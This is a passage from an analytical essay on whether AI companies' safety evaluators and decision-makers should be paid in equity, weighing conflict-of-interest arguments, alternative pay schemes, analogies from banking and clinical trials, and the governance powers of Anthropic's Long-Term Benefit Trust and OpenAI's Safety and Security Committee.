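Each side is right about some officers, because the financial incentive depends on how much control an officer has over the decision. Suppose an officer holds $2 million of stock and a decision would lower the price by 5%. An officer who makes the decision alone would lose $100,000. An officer who contributes one of many test results, and has a one-in-ten chance of changing the outcome, has an expected loss of $10,000 from reporting bad news. That is still a significant sum, and everyone else on the team has an incentive in the same direction, so small distortions would add up instead of cancelling out.

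This is a problem for Scholl's proposal. The people with the final say have the strongest incentive, and cash pay tends to be least effective for them because of the stock they already own. A company that took the argument seriously would probably have to give someone else the final decision as well as change how it pays the evaluators.

Some readers thought that anyone whose judgment equity could sway was wrong for the job. Scholl replied that it will rarely be obvious that a particular decision puts human survival at stake, and that even honorable people tend to rationalize when the facts are ambiguous. How much equity affects judgment is an empirical question, but he is surely right that the facts will often be ambiguous, as Anthropic's threshold for AI speeding up research illustrates.

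### Would cash solve it, and cheaply?

Paying in cash would stop new equity grants from increasing a safety officer's financial stake in the company, though the officer would still hold any stock granted earlier and could still lose the job. One reader estimated that replacing the equity of a thousand mid-level staff with cash would cost about $600 million a year, but another pointed out that only a small fraction of staff work on evaluations.

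The company would also have to decide exactly who the evaluators are, which it may never have done. The reader who made the $600 million estimate thought this was worth doing anyway, but that it would make it harder for people to move in and out of the role. A cash salary would also only partly remove the conflict for an engineer who spends a year on evaluations and expects to return to building models, because that engineer also expects to receive stock again.

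### Carlsmith's four policies

Scholl raised the issue again when Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on AI risk, joined Anthropic to work on the character of its Claude models. Scholl asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking equity, given that he might one day judge further training or deployment to be unsafe.

Carlsmith granted that equity creates a real conflict of interest, because people with influence over trade-offs between safety and commercial success lose money when they decide for safety. He thought this applied above all to leaders, who have outsized holdings and influence. He wrote that equity could do harm by biasing what people believe, for instance about the result of a safety test, or by giving them a reason to want something bad for the world even if their beliefs stayed unbiased. He also saw some value in letting outsiders verify that nobody had such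 a conflict, but he was more concerned about the conflict itself.

He accepted the equity, partly because of what he could donate and partly for the security and freedom it would give him, but said he might give it up later. He noted that he would have a conflict of interest even before any of it vested, because he would receive the stock if he stayed.

More useful for the general question is his list of the policies that people run together when they say safety staff shouldn't hold equity:

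| Policy | Who bears the cost | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay all staff in cash | The company | The amount of cash it would need |
| Pay safety staff in cash, at the same total value | The company | Agreeing what "the same value" is |
| Pay safety staff less than their colleagues | Safety staff | Good people choose other jobs |
| Expect safety staff to turn down equity voluntarily | The safety staff who comply | It selects for the people who least need it |

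The most far-reaching option is to pay everyone in cash. One of Scholl's readers favored removing equity from all technical and policy staff, to eliminate one distortion in the company's thinking. The company would also no longer need to decide who counts as an evaluator. But OpenAI's stock pay equalled nearly half its revenue in 2025, and few companies could find that much extra cash without raising it from investors.

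Scholl's own proposal is the second policy. Its difficulty is that cash and stock worth the same when granted can be worth very different amounts later. Anthropic's valuation, for instance, rose about 25-fold between January 2025 and its listing. A safety officer who took $500,000 in cash in January 2025 would have had $500,000 at the listing, while a colleague who took the same amount in stock could have had up to $12.5 million, less dilution from newly issued shares. The stock could instead have collapsed, so the two packages may well have been a fair swap at the time, but it would be hard to persuade the officer of that afterwards.

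Carlsmith worried that lower pay would make safety roles less attractive than jobs building more capable models. He thought this would matter most for strong researchers who are somewhat interested in safety and care a lot about money, a group he expected to grow as safety problems became more prominent.

The last policy, informal pressure to turn down equity, is what remains if companies change nothing. Equity is such a large part of the pay that turning it down means a very large pay cut. The people most likely to accept that cut care least about money, and their judgment was probably least at risk already. Carlsmith noted that the same expectation could apply to all staff, which would at least avoid penalizing people for choosing to work on safety.

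### Other ways to pay

One of Scholl's readers proposed rewarding good safety decisions with "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company or the world produced AI that safely and massively improved life. An officer who held it would have no financial reason to approve a dangerous model. But they would have a reason to avoid a lasting halt, because a model that was never released wouldn't trigger the payout. If the payout depended on AI going well regardless of who built it, the incentive would be very weak, because one officer would have so little influence over the result. Someone would also have to judge whether the world had improved enough, perhaps decades later, and the officer would need an ordinary salary until then.

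Another reader suggested paying evaluators nothing until events had proved them right, then giving them a huge prize. The immediate objection was that only people with other income could take the job, and that anyone short of money would be open to pressure from whoever supplied it. Also, if the company heeds a warning and shelves the model, nobody can show that the disaster would have happened, so prizes would go mostly to people whose warnings the company ignored. Prizes would also reward alarms but never a correct finding that a model is safe, so evaluators would again have a financial interest, this time in finding danger.

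A reader of the dialogue between habryka and TurnTrout suggested a way around the delay. Soon after someone decides to stop a model, investors could buy the credit for that decision, betting that philanthropists would later judge it wise and buy the credit at a higher price. The reader conceded that no such market is mature enough yet to rely on.

TurnTrout wanted a more modest change, in which Google would give him a fixed dollar value of shares at each vesting date instead of a fixed number. Suppose an Anthropic officer were due $250,000 of stock next quarter on these terms. At $83 a share, the officer would receive about 3,010 shares, and if the price fell 5%, the officer would receive about 3,170. An officer who sold them the same day would be indifferent to the share price, and the company would not have to pay cash. But staff of private companies, and anyone with inside information,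 often can't sell the same day.

The two also discussed a private contract under which an investor would buy each batch of shares as it vested, at a price agreed in advance. The contract would end if TurnTrout left Google. They guessed that researchers might pay a premium of about 5% for this. TurnTrout then received his employment contract and found that Google prohibits employees from hedging its stock, which he thought "probably kills most workarounds".

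He could still have promised to donate any gain above the current value of his shares. But he would have borne any losses himself, and would still have wanted the charity to get the money. Plain cash seems the easiest of these schemes to run and the hardest to game.

### Pay rules in banks and clinical trials

Two other fields already restrict how people in comparable jobs earn their money. Banks employ control staff in risk management, compliance and internal audit to check the decisions of colleagues who make the profits. The European Union's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013) requires banks' pay policies to be consistent with sound risk management and to promote it. Article 92 requires control staff to be independent of the business units they oversee, and requires banks to pay them for meeting the objectives of their own function, whatever the results of the units they check. A risk officer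 who vets a trading desk's positions cannot receive a bonus that rises with the desk's profits. The European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, sets out the detail in its *Guidelines on sound remuneration policies under CRD*, which still applied in 2026.

This supports Scholl's principle better than it supports his remedy. The directive separates a control officer's pay from the unit's results, but not from the bank's. It generally requires banks to pay at least half of the bonuses of senior staff, including the heads of control functions, in shares or similar instruments. That may be a reasonable compromise at a large bank, because one desk's results seldom move the bank's share price. At Anthropic or OpenAI, the business that the safety officer checks is nearly the whole company, so company stock is close to a bonus based on the unit's results. Google DeepMind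 is closer to the bank case, because it is one part of Alphabet.

The nearest match to Scholl's remedy is medicine's data monitoring committee, a small group of experts who review a clinical trial's results while it is still running and recommend whether the sponsor, usually a drug company, should continue, change or stop it. According to the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), members should have no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from their pay for serving on the committee. That would exclude anyone who holds stock in the sponsor or in a direct competitor.

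The 2006 version suggested only that members "generally have no" such ties, according to the law firm Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026) indicates that the newer text was still a draft in July 2026. Even a final version would be a recommendation, so drug companies follow a norm here more than a law.

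The committee's decision closely resembles a threshold call. The committee sees alarming data before almost anyone else, a decision to stop the trial can cost the sponsor a great deal, and the sponsor has the final say. But committee members are outside experts who serve part-time, so they lose far less by giving up a financial tie to one drug company than a full-time AI researcher would by giving up equity.

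The FDA also advises against appointing people known to have strong views on the treatment, because they may have an intellectual conflict of interest. The same rule would disqualify many AI safety researchers, who often entered the field because of strong views about the danger. And the agency warns that too rigid a definition of independence may exclude the most knowledgeable people, who have usually had past dealings with others in their field.

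The origin of these committees is a reason not to expect too much from cash pay. An advisory group to the US National Heart Institute proposed them in 1967, when government agencies ran the trials in question and nobody involved stood to gain from a share price. The group was concerned that people closely involved in designing and running a trial could not be fully objective about its results.

### The EU code of practice

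European regulators have asked AI companies for something similar, but in much vaguer terms. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a set of commitments that developers can adopt to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), following the code is optional because companies can show compliance in other ways. The Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026.

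Under Measure 8.3, companies that sign the code promise to promote "a healthy risk culture" and to ensure that those responsible for managing risks take a reasoned and balanced approach. One of the measure's seven examples of a healthy culture is that the company sets incentives for its risk staff, and gives them enough independence, to "discourage excessive systemic-risk-taking and encourage an unbiased assessment" of its models.

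That describes Scholl's aim almost exactly, but it is only an example of an indicator, and the measure doesn't mention shares, options or any other form of pay. A company could plausibly argue that it meets the standard by protecting risk staff from dismissal, or even that long vesting periods encourage them to think long term. The code is stricter about outsiders. To count as independent, an external evaluator must not depend financially on the developer and must have suitable conflict-of-interest policies. Anthropic's own policy is also stricter about outsiders than about staff.

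No frontier developer appears to have announced a change in how it pays its risk staff in response to Measure 8.3. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the 2025 safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the code's governance measures. This makes it easier to compare who is responsible for what, but a framework can assign every responsibility clearly without addressing pay. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, drafted its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for developers to borrow from. It draws mainly on the code and has a separate section on healthy risk culture.

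A developer might have changed its pay privately. Companies that follow the code must keep records of their main risk-management processes and decisions and show them to the EU's AI Office on request, so the office could ask how a company pays the people who assess its models. OpenAI, at least, signed the code but was still offering equity with its head of preparedness job in December 2025, five months after the Commission published it.

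## The case for letting safety staff hold equity

Most people who defend equity for safety staff accept that it creates a conflict of interest, but think it also does some good or that the conflict does less harm than Scholl fears. One of Scholl's readers presented two of the arguments, about costly warnings and about belonging, as the strongest objection they knew of to paying evaluators in cash. That reader thought the case for equity would be pretty good if every evaluator were an incorruptible altruist, but sided with Scholl given how AI companies actually work.

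### Warnings that cost money

A costly signal persuades people because it would be expensive to fake. Scholl's reader suggested that evaluators should have "as much skin in the game as other employees", so that everyone can see they also stand to lose money if they do something that might shut the company down. An officer paid only in cash has no equity to lose, so colleagues may suspect that the same decision was easy.

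Another participant thought this was backwards. An evaluator should estimate the risk objectively, and the company should then do what it had committed to do at that level of risk. If its response depends on how loyal the evaluator seems, or on what they lost by reporting the finding, the company's risk management is broken.

Scholl's reader agreed, but did not expect companies to have unbroken risk management, and said it is hard to choose the right actions in advance. Anthropic's trouble with its threshold for AI speeding up research supports this. As long as deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on judgment, the people who assess the models will have to persuade someone.

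But costly signals have a drawback that neither of them raised. The cost makes warnings more credible only if it deters some of them, and some of those may be correct. Suppose two officers review the same 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous. The officer paid in cash flags 18 of the dangerous models and 24 of the 80 harmless ones. The officer with equity wants more proof before speaking up, and flags 12 of the dangerous models and 8 of the harmless ones.

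| | Officer paid in cash | Officer with equity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings | 42, of which 18 are correct (43%) | 20, of which 12 are correct (60%) |
| Models cleared | 58, of which 2 are dangerous (3%) | 80, of which 8 are dangerous (10%) |

Colleagues would be right to take the second officer's warnings more seriously and to trust that officer's reassurances less. The numbers are invented, and equity might do better than in this example if it mainly deterred careless or insincere warnings. But when the evidence is ambiguous, someone who needs more proof before raising an alarm will probably also keep quiet about some real dangers. Developers release far more models than they hold back, so it matters a great deal whether people can believe an officer who says a model is safe.

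### Colleagues and the public

Carlsmith (2025) announced his move to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. In the online discussion of the essay, one participant argued that the value of a warning that costs the speaker money depends on who hears it. Inside the company, a safety researcher can tell colleagues that a delay is bad for everyone's equity, including the researcher's own, but that "we gotta do what's right". The colleagues know roughly what a delay would do to the share price.

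People outside the company often can't tell what is in its interest. The participant had once expected warnings that could cost the speaker money to persuade the public too, but had changed their mind because so many people believe that AI companies talk about extinction to attract business. Someone who believes that will assume a researcher who owns stock is giving the warning to profit from it, while colleagues would see that the researcher stands to lose money. The suspicion isn't absurd, since Anthropic's November disclosure may have attracted some investors.

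Jacob Coxon tried to address this suspicion when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI. In his resignation post, which drew more than 115 million views, he insisted that the fears of people building AI were not a marketing stunt. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Mills reported that he had been at the company for four months and that, by his account, staff had to stay for six months before any stock vested.

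Coxon's resignation was a costly signal, but it also left him without Anthropic stock. An officer who keeps both the job and the equity can't assure the public that they have no financial stake in the company. Coxon still owned stock in OpenAI, his previous employer, which gave him some interest in its success, although a warning about the whole industry was more likely to lower the stock's value than raise it.

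Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, stayed at the company and replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He said this ten weeks before the company listed, and he is presumably paid partly in stock, like nearly everyone else there. His colleagues would have understood far better than most of the public that such a statement could cost him and them money.

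Holden Karnofsky had to persuade outsiders while his household held a very large equity stake. In April 2024, before he joined Anthropic, he moved to the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, to work on AI risk. Scholl asked whether the conflict worried him, and guessed that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused. Karnofsky (2024), in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, answered that nearly everything he advocated would, if anything, lower the value of that equity. He added that he had said publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him.

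That costly-signal argument is fair but limited. Listeners have to know which policies would hurt AI companies before they can give Karnofsky credit on that basis, and companies sometimes benefit from rules that burden their smaller rivals more. He didn't expect to reassure everyone, and he asked people to weigh the conflict for themselves and judge his arguments on their merits.

### Belonging

Equity may also affect whether colleagues accept a safety officer as one of their own. Scholl's reader argued that if evaluators are ordinary employees on ordinary terms, other staff will feel some loyalty to them and be more likely to respect a decision that costs the company a lot. The evaluators will also be less likely to see themselves as members of a rival "AI safety" tribe.

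This matters if the weak point is how the company responds to warnings. Cash pay might make an evaluator more willing to raise an alarm, but that does little good if the engineers and executives who hear it decide it came from someone who never wanted the company to succeed. Scholl's reader thought a key question was how much of the danger comes from evaluators misjudging the risk and how much from everyone else ignoring them.

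If an adverse threshold call took 5% off Anthropic's offering price, the company's staff would lose about $11.6 billion between them. A safety officer who held equity would share in that loss, so colleagues at least couldn't object that the call cost the officer nothing.

Equity is a rather blunt way to create this solidarity, however. A recent hire with $500,000 of stock is hardly in the same position as an early employee with $100 million. People probably come to trust each other more by working on the same problems for years, which an evaluator paid in cash can also do. Resentment would be harder to avoid if the stock soared and the evaluator had only cash, but the evaluator would be the one who felt it.

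Colleagues listen more readily to an evaluator they regard as a friend, but that evaluator also has more reason to avoid a finding that would cost them money, whether or not the evaluator owns any stock. A company that wants evaluators to belong therefore has to accept some loss of independence.

### Money for good causes

Carlsmith told Scholl that the sum was too large to turn down casually. He first mentioned that he could donate it, but he was frank that he also cared about money for reasons unrelated to charity. The money would make him more secure and let him fund his own projects, buy back time and energy, help his family and perhaps raise children.

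He also thought that many people who share the outlook of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, should be glad that some Anthropic staff, including some leaders and safety researchers, had kept their equity. He added that this would depend on how much those staff ended up giving and to what causes.

The sums can be very large because Anthropic matches the gifts. According to Drake Thomas, who worked on the company's pretraining team, the match covers up to half of the equity of relatively early employees and up to a quarter for later ones. An early employee with $10 million of stock could pledge $5 million and, with a three-to-one match, send $20 million to charity. A later employee with the same holding could pledge $2.5 million and, with a one-to-one match, send $5 million. If either had refused the equity, the charities would have received none of this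 money.

But this is mostly an argument for paying safety staff well. Someone who receives the same value in cash can give it away too, and a company that matches gifts of stock could match gifts of cash. The charities would lose some tax advantages and the chance of a large rise in the share price, but they would also avoid the risk of a collapse. The donation argument is strong against asking safety staff to turn down equity and accept a pay cut, but much weaker against Scholl's own proposal, which would replace the equity with cash.

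Giving the stock away doesn't end the employee's interest in the company's success either, because the charities still gain when the price rises. Thomas, who had made a legally binding pledge to donate half his equity, agreed that this was a source of bias but argued that his own shares added very little to it. His colleagues would give to much the same causes from vastly larger holdings, so he said he would have had 99% as much charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed if he had owned nothing.

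He is probably right that the causes overlap. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes the company's extensive ties to effective altruism, including through Karnofsky, who co-founded two of its best-known organisations.

Thomas has shown that cash pay wouldn't remove this bias, but that is more a limit on Scholl's remedy than a reason to hold stock. The bias may be less dangerous than ordinary greed in one respect, because a donor who wants to save lives should also count the lives that a disaster would take. The remaining danger is self-deception. A safety officer may notice that they want a bigger house more easily than they notice that they want a favorable test result for the sake of malaria research.

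Some participants were also impatient with the idea of giving later. One said there is no point in being a rich philanthropist if the world ends before you spend the money.

### How much does equity affect judgment?

Thomas didn't think his equity affected his decisions much at all. He offered several pieces of evidence:

- He had found it easy to pledge half the stock, and his personal wealth hadn't weighed much in the decision.
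- When he argued inside Anthropic for things that would cost it money, he wasn't sure he had ever thought about his shares.
- Someone whom equity really steered would put far more effort into reducing their taxes than he did.

He thought that social and professional surroundings distorted people's judgment far more than equity did. He guessed that the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco affected how a person thought about AI at least ten times as much. He also listed his enjoyment of a secure, high-status job, his fear of hurting people's feelings or saying something wrong, and the appeal of being among insiders. He described the effect of his equity as a "tiny tiny fraction" of the effect of these influences.

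The obvious objection is that people can't observe everything that influences them, so not thinking about money is poor evidence that it has no effect on them. Thomas granted that an outsider should find this plausible, and said that was why he had also given other reasons.

The tax argument is the most interesting of those because it rests on behaviour rather than introspection. Still, a person might easily neglect tax planning, which is tedious and deliberate work, and yet read an ambiguous test result generously, which takes no effort. Another participant, apparently a colleague, said they had spent much of the year planning their taxes and donations and helping others at the company do the same. Some staff evidently do work hard to increase the value of their equity, even if they mean to give it away.

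Even if Thomas is right about the relative sizes of the social and financial influences, equity could still do harm. One participant accepted that having all your friends and colleagues believe something is probably worse for your judgment than owning stock, and concluded that safety staff should both turn down equity and plan how to resist their friends' influence. A company can also change how it pays staff more quickly and easily than it can change who they socialize with.

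This argument is also in tension with the one about costly warnings. If equity has almost no effect on what people say, it doesn't stop them from giving weak warnings, and colleagues have no reason to find their warnings more convincing. Scholl's reader noticed part of this problem and conceded that the signal might be weaker from people who clearly don't care about money, though not caring might itself earn them some credibility. A defender of equity can claim that it affects judgment a little and so adds a little credibility, but can't claim that it barely affects judgment and still makes warnings much more credible.

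### Researchers and the people who decide

These arguments are strongest for a researcher who advises. Such a researcher has to persuade colleagues, which a shared stake may make easier, and others can check the analysis before acting on it. Karnofsky made a similar point about his job at Carnegie, where he would have no authority over grants and could only make arguments.

Someone like Dario Amodei or Jared Kaplan, who makes the final decision on a Risk Report, has much less need to persuade colleagues or be accepted by them. The donation argument still applies to them, since the seven co-founders have pledged stock worth about $111 billion at the offering price. But a larger holding can do more harm as well as more good, and the harm also grows with its owner's control over the decision.

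Thomas's testimony doesn't apply well to a safety officer either. He was describing arguing for costly measures, which is different from having to approve them, and he warned that other people might vary a lot. He also agreed that Carlsmith plausibly should have turned down equity, because Carlsmith was more likely to end up in a position where the public needed to see that he had no conflict of interest.

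One possible reason for the final decision-maker to keep a stake is that losing money by pausing would make the warning more credible. In an interview, Karnofsky said that if it was unclear whether a model was dangerous, the big question would be what a pause could accomplish. Governments and rival companies, he said, might take it as proof that the danger was real, or they might laugh at the "hypesters" and carry on. A founder who gives up $1 billion by pausing is harder to laugh at, but the prospect of losing that money is also a reason not to pause.

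Founders can also argue that they need their shares for the votes. Karnofsky gave this as one reason his wife, Anthropic's president, had no plans to sell all of hers. Another was that he couldn't claim to be impartial while married to her anyway. Thomas bought a copy of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from Delaware and found that, as of late 2025, investors could override the Long-Term Benefit Trust only with 85% of the voting stock or with large portions of several separate classes of stock, including 75% of the founders' shares. A founder who sold out might therefore have made the trust easier to override. This argument is probably weaker now that the co-founders have their special voting share, and it never applied to ordinary safety staff, whose holdings are too small to affect a vote.

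Carlsmith planned to accept the equity for now and reconsider if his role or influence changed. He also meant to keep his finances secure enough that he could comfortably leave the company or see its stock lose value. This is a sensible way to treat a researcher and a decision-maker differently, but if the stock rises as it did before the listing, someone who waits for a promotion before giving up their shares may have far more to give up.

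## The case that only outsiders can be disinterested

A safety officer who takes no stock still has a job to lose, colleagues who own stock, and a chief executive who may own billions of dollars of it. Some people conclude that no change in pay can fix this, and that a company should leave safety judgments to people who don't work for it. These outsiders have no equity to lose, and if they earn their living elsewhere, the company can't threaten their income either.

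Frontier developers already rely on a few outsiders of this kind. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee have formal powers, outside evaluators have begun to work inside both companies, and the researcher Dan Hendrycks advised xAI for a dollar. Most of them probably count as financially disinterested, but it is much less clear that they could stop a dangerous model.

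### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced the trust in 2023. It argued that AI might do enormous harm to the general public, who have no contract with the company and so can't bargain with it, while ordinary directors answer only to stockholders. Anthropic called the trust "a different kind of stockholder". The trust owns a single Class T share, which lets it vote for directors but gives it no claim on profits.

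In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) stated in *Ben Bernanke appointed to Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees "hold no equity in Anthropic". A fee from the company wouldn't make them less disinterested, provided it didn't rise with the share price. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined that July, and Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. The newest trustee is Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Kahn (2026) reported his appointment in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic went public.

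Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, of whom only Shah remains. Since then, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trustees have chosen new members themselves, by majority vote and after notifying a committee of the board. Terms last one year and are renewable without limit. A trustee who wants to stay therefore needs the votes of the other trustees, and can annoy the chief executive without risking the seat.

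Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, was more cautious. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), he called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence.

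A trustee who owns no shares would also have a reason to want a higher share price if they ran a charity that received money from Anthropic or its staff. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into a Public Benefit Fund, and its staff have pledged much more to good causes. A simple rule barring trustees' charities from accepting this money would remove the conflict.

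The trust's main power is to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Few decisions on Risk Reports need the trustees' approval, but since April 2026 the trustees have been able to request an outside review of a report and approve the reviewers.

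That last power may be more useful than it sounds. The trustees are part-time and none of the current four is an AI researcher, so they would struggle to find a flaw in a long technical report, but a reviewer they trust could find it for them.

Suppose, though, that Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan approved a model that the trustees thought too dangerous. The trustees couldn't block the release. They would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected, and those directors would then have to win a board vote to order the chief executive to stop the release. This could take weeks, and a release can't easily be undone. Frazier also found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires executives to defer to the board on whether to release a model.

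The directors in the middle of this chain may not be disinterested either. Anthropic describes the trustees as disinterested, and it noted in 2023 that companies often pay directors in stock. One sitting director, Yasmin Razavi, is a partner at Spark Capital, which invested in Anthropic.

In October 2026, the trust also had a majority of board seats but not of sitting directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), explains that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three others: Razavi, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. Owning $20 billion of Anthropic stock wouldn't count as a conflict if the charter uses the term as Delaware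 law generally does.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who read the whole filing, complained instead that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). The first trustees included Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Bernanke and his colleagues have better experience of running institutions under pressure, and probably fewer friends at the company. People who know the field well enough to judge a model have usually worked with the people who built it, so few candidates for the trust have both expertise and distance from the company.

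### How founders and employees can overrule the trust

Until the listing, outsiders did not know many of the trust's rules. In early October, loops complained that neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public. Four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still said the trust had enormous influence and undisclosed rules.

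The prospectus describes two new kinds of share that affect the trust's power. The co-founders hold a special voting share, called Class F, through a joint company. Other employees receive Class E shares, which Anthropic says carry votes "only on certain limited matters" and no economic rights. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust.

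Employees also have a say over one of the trust's four directors. The board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for that "designated" seat and put it to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. The same applies if the trust removes the designated director without alleging misconduct. The trust has four of the seven board seats, so it needs this one for a majority.

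Daniela Amodei, a co-founder with about $20 billion of Anthropic stock, sits on the company's nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic qualifies as one because of the trust's power over the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The trust's power therefore allows Amodei to sit on the committee that can contest the trust's choices.

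There are decent reasons to have an override. In 2023 Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said such things are rarely right the first time. Trustees who pick their own successors could drift away from the company's mission or become incompetent, and someone should be able to correct that. The earlier design left the correction to very large majorities of stockholders, which gave outside investors a part in it.

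Giving founders and employees the power to overrule the trust keeps it away from investors who care only about profit. Neither group can use it alone, and many of Anthropic's staff are seriously worried about AI, so they might well side with cautious trustees. But the two groups together hold at least $232 billion of Anthropic stock. If the trust tried to force a long pause, the people who could overrule it would have the most to lose. The Class E shares have no economic value of their own, but this hardly reduces the conflict of interest, because nearly all the employees who vote them also own ordinary shares.

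The Class F share could reduce the conflict over time. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a co-founder can give away 98% of their stock and keep a say in how the share votes. Founders who carried out their pledges to charity would still have influence over the company, but much less money at stake in how they used it. If most of them can't agree on a vote, the Class F share follows the split among ordinary shares. The share disappears once the number of founders at the company has stayed below three for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, but until then the trust's independence depends partly on the restraint of people who own the stock.

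### OpenAI's 2019 rule

OpenAI once had a rule that addressed this problem. When it announced a profit-making partnership under its non-profit board in *OpenAI LP* (2019), it said that only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the non-profit's mission, including decisions about payouts to investors and employees.

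The rule resembled the federal statute more than Delaware's test. It disqualified people for owning a stake in the business, even though every other investor shared the same interest. It would plausibly have covered a decision to shelve a valuable model. But it applied only once someone had judged that a decision involved a conflict, and a director who saw no conflict between safety and profit would presumably have seen no reason to step aside.

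In November 2023 OpenAI's board voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, but could not uphold its decision. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, investors put heavy pressure on the board, and Altman was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. At the time, investors were preparing to buy staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk.

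Money wasn't the only reason for the revolt. Many employees admired Altman and thought the board had behaved badly. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than a concern about safety, had led to the firing, so the episode didn't test whether disinterested directors can stop a dangerous model. But a board that needs its staff to carry out its decisions can't ignore what they stand to lose, even when it is trying to halt a release. OpenAI's employees prevailed in 2023 without a formal vote, which Anthropic's employees have on some of these matters.

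OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 replaced the partnership with a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The restructuring gave OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee a stronger power than any Anthropic's trustees have. Under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, the committee, which is part of the Foundation's board, can require changes to safety procedures. Stokel-Walker reported that it can even halt a model's release when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

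Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, and the California agreement gives him the right to observe the company's board meetings and receive its information about safety. Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, joined the committee in September 2026, also as a Foundation director and a non-voting observer at the company. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and many other directors sit on both.

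This separation is sensible because a director helps set the company's strategy and shares responsibility for its results, which makes it awkward for them to halt its main product. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many people on both boards, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

In the same restructuring, Delaware's attorney general also secured a rule that the company's directors may consider only its mission on questions of safety and security, and must disregard stockholders' financial interests. The rule is admirable, but it lets directors keep any shares they own, and nobody can check what a director was weighing when they voted.

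Much less is public about the committee members' own money. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement, *Paul Christiano joins OpenAI Foundation Board*, gave no details of his pay or investments. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. The company began granting staff profit participation units during that time, but the public can't tell whether he received any or still holds them. As a US charity, the Foundation has to list its directors' pay in a public tax return, but the return for 2026 isn't due until 2027 and doesn't have to include their personal shareholdings.

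A stock listing may not reveal much about whether Kolter and Christiano hold OpenAI equity. A company's prospectus has to show what its own directors own, and neither of them is a director of the company. Keeping them off that board makes them more independent of it, but also exempts them from the usual disclosure. If neither holds any OpenAI equity, the company could easily publish a statement saying so.

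Kolter also co-founded Gray Swan AI, a security company that tests how easily people can get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI described a partnership with Gray Swan in the 2024 system card for its o1 models. A contract like that isn't equity, and a tester's business may even grow when developers are more careful, but an auditor with the same tie would at least have to disclose it.

It is also unclear how the committee uses its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask OpenAI to delay a release until certain safeguards were ready. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

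Another weakness is that a release goes ahead unless the committee steps in. If every release needed the committee's approval, doubt would be a reason to wait. Instead, members have to be confident enough to overrule the company mid-launch, relying mostly on information it provides. The Foundation's full board appoints the members and could presumably replace them, though it would have to explain itself to two attorneys general.

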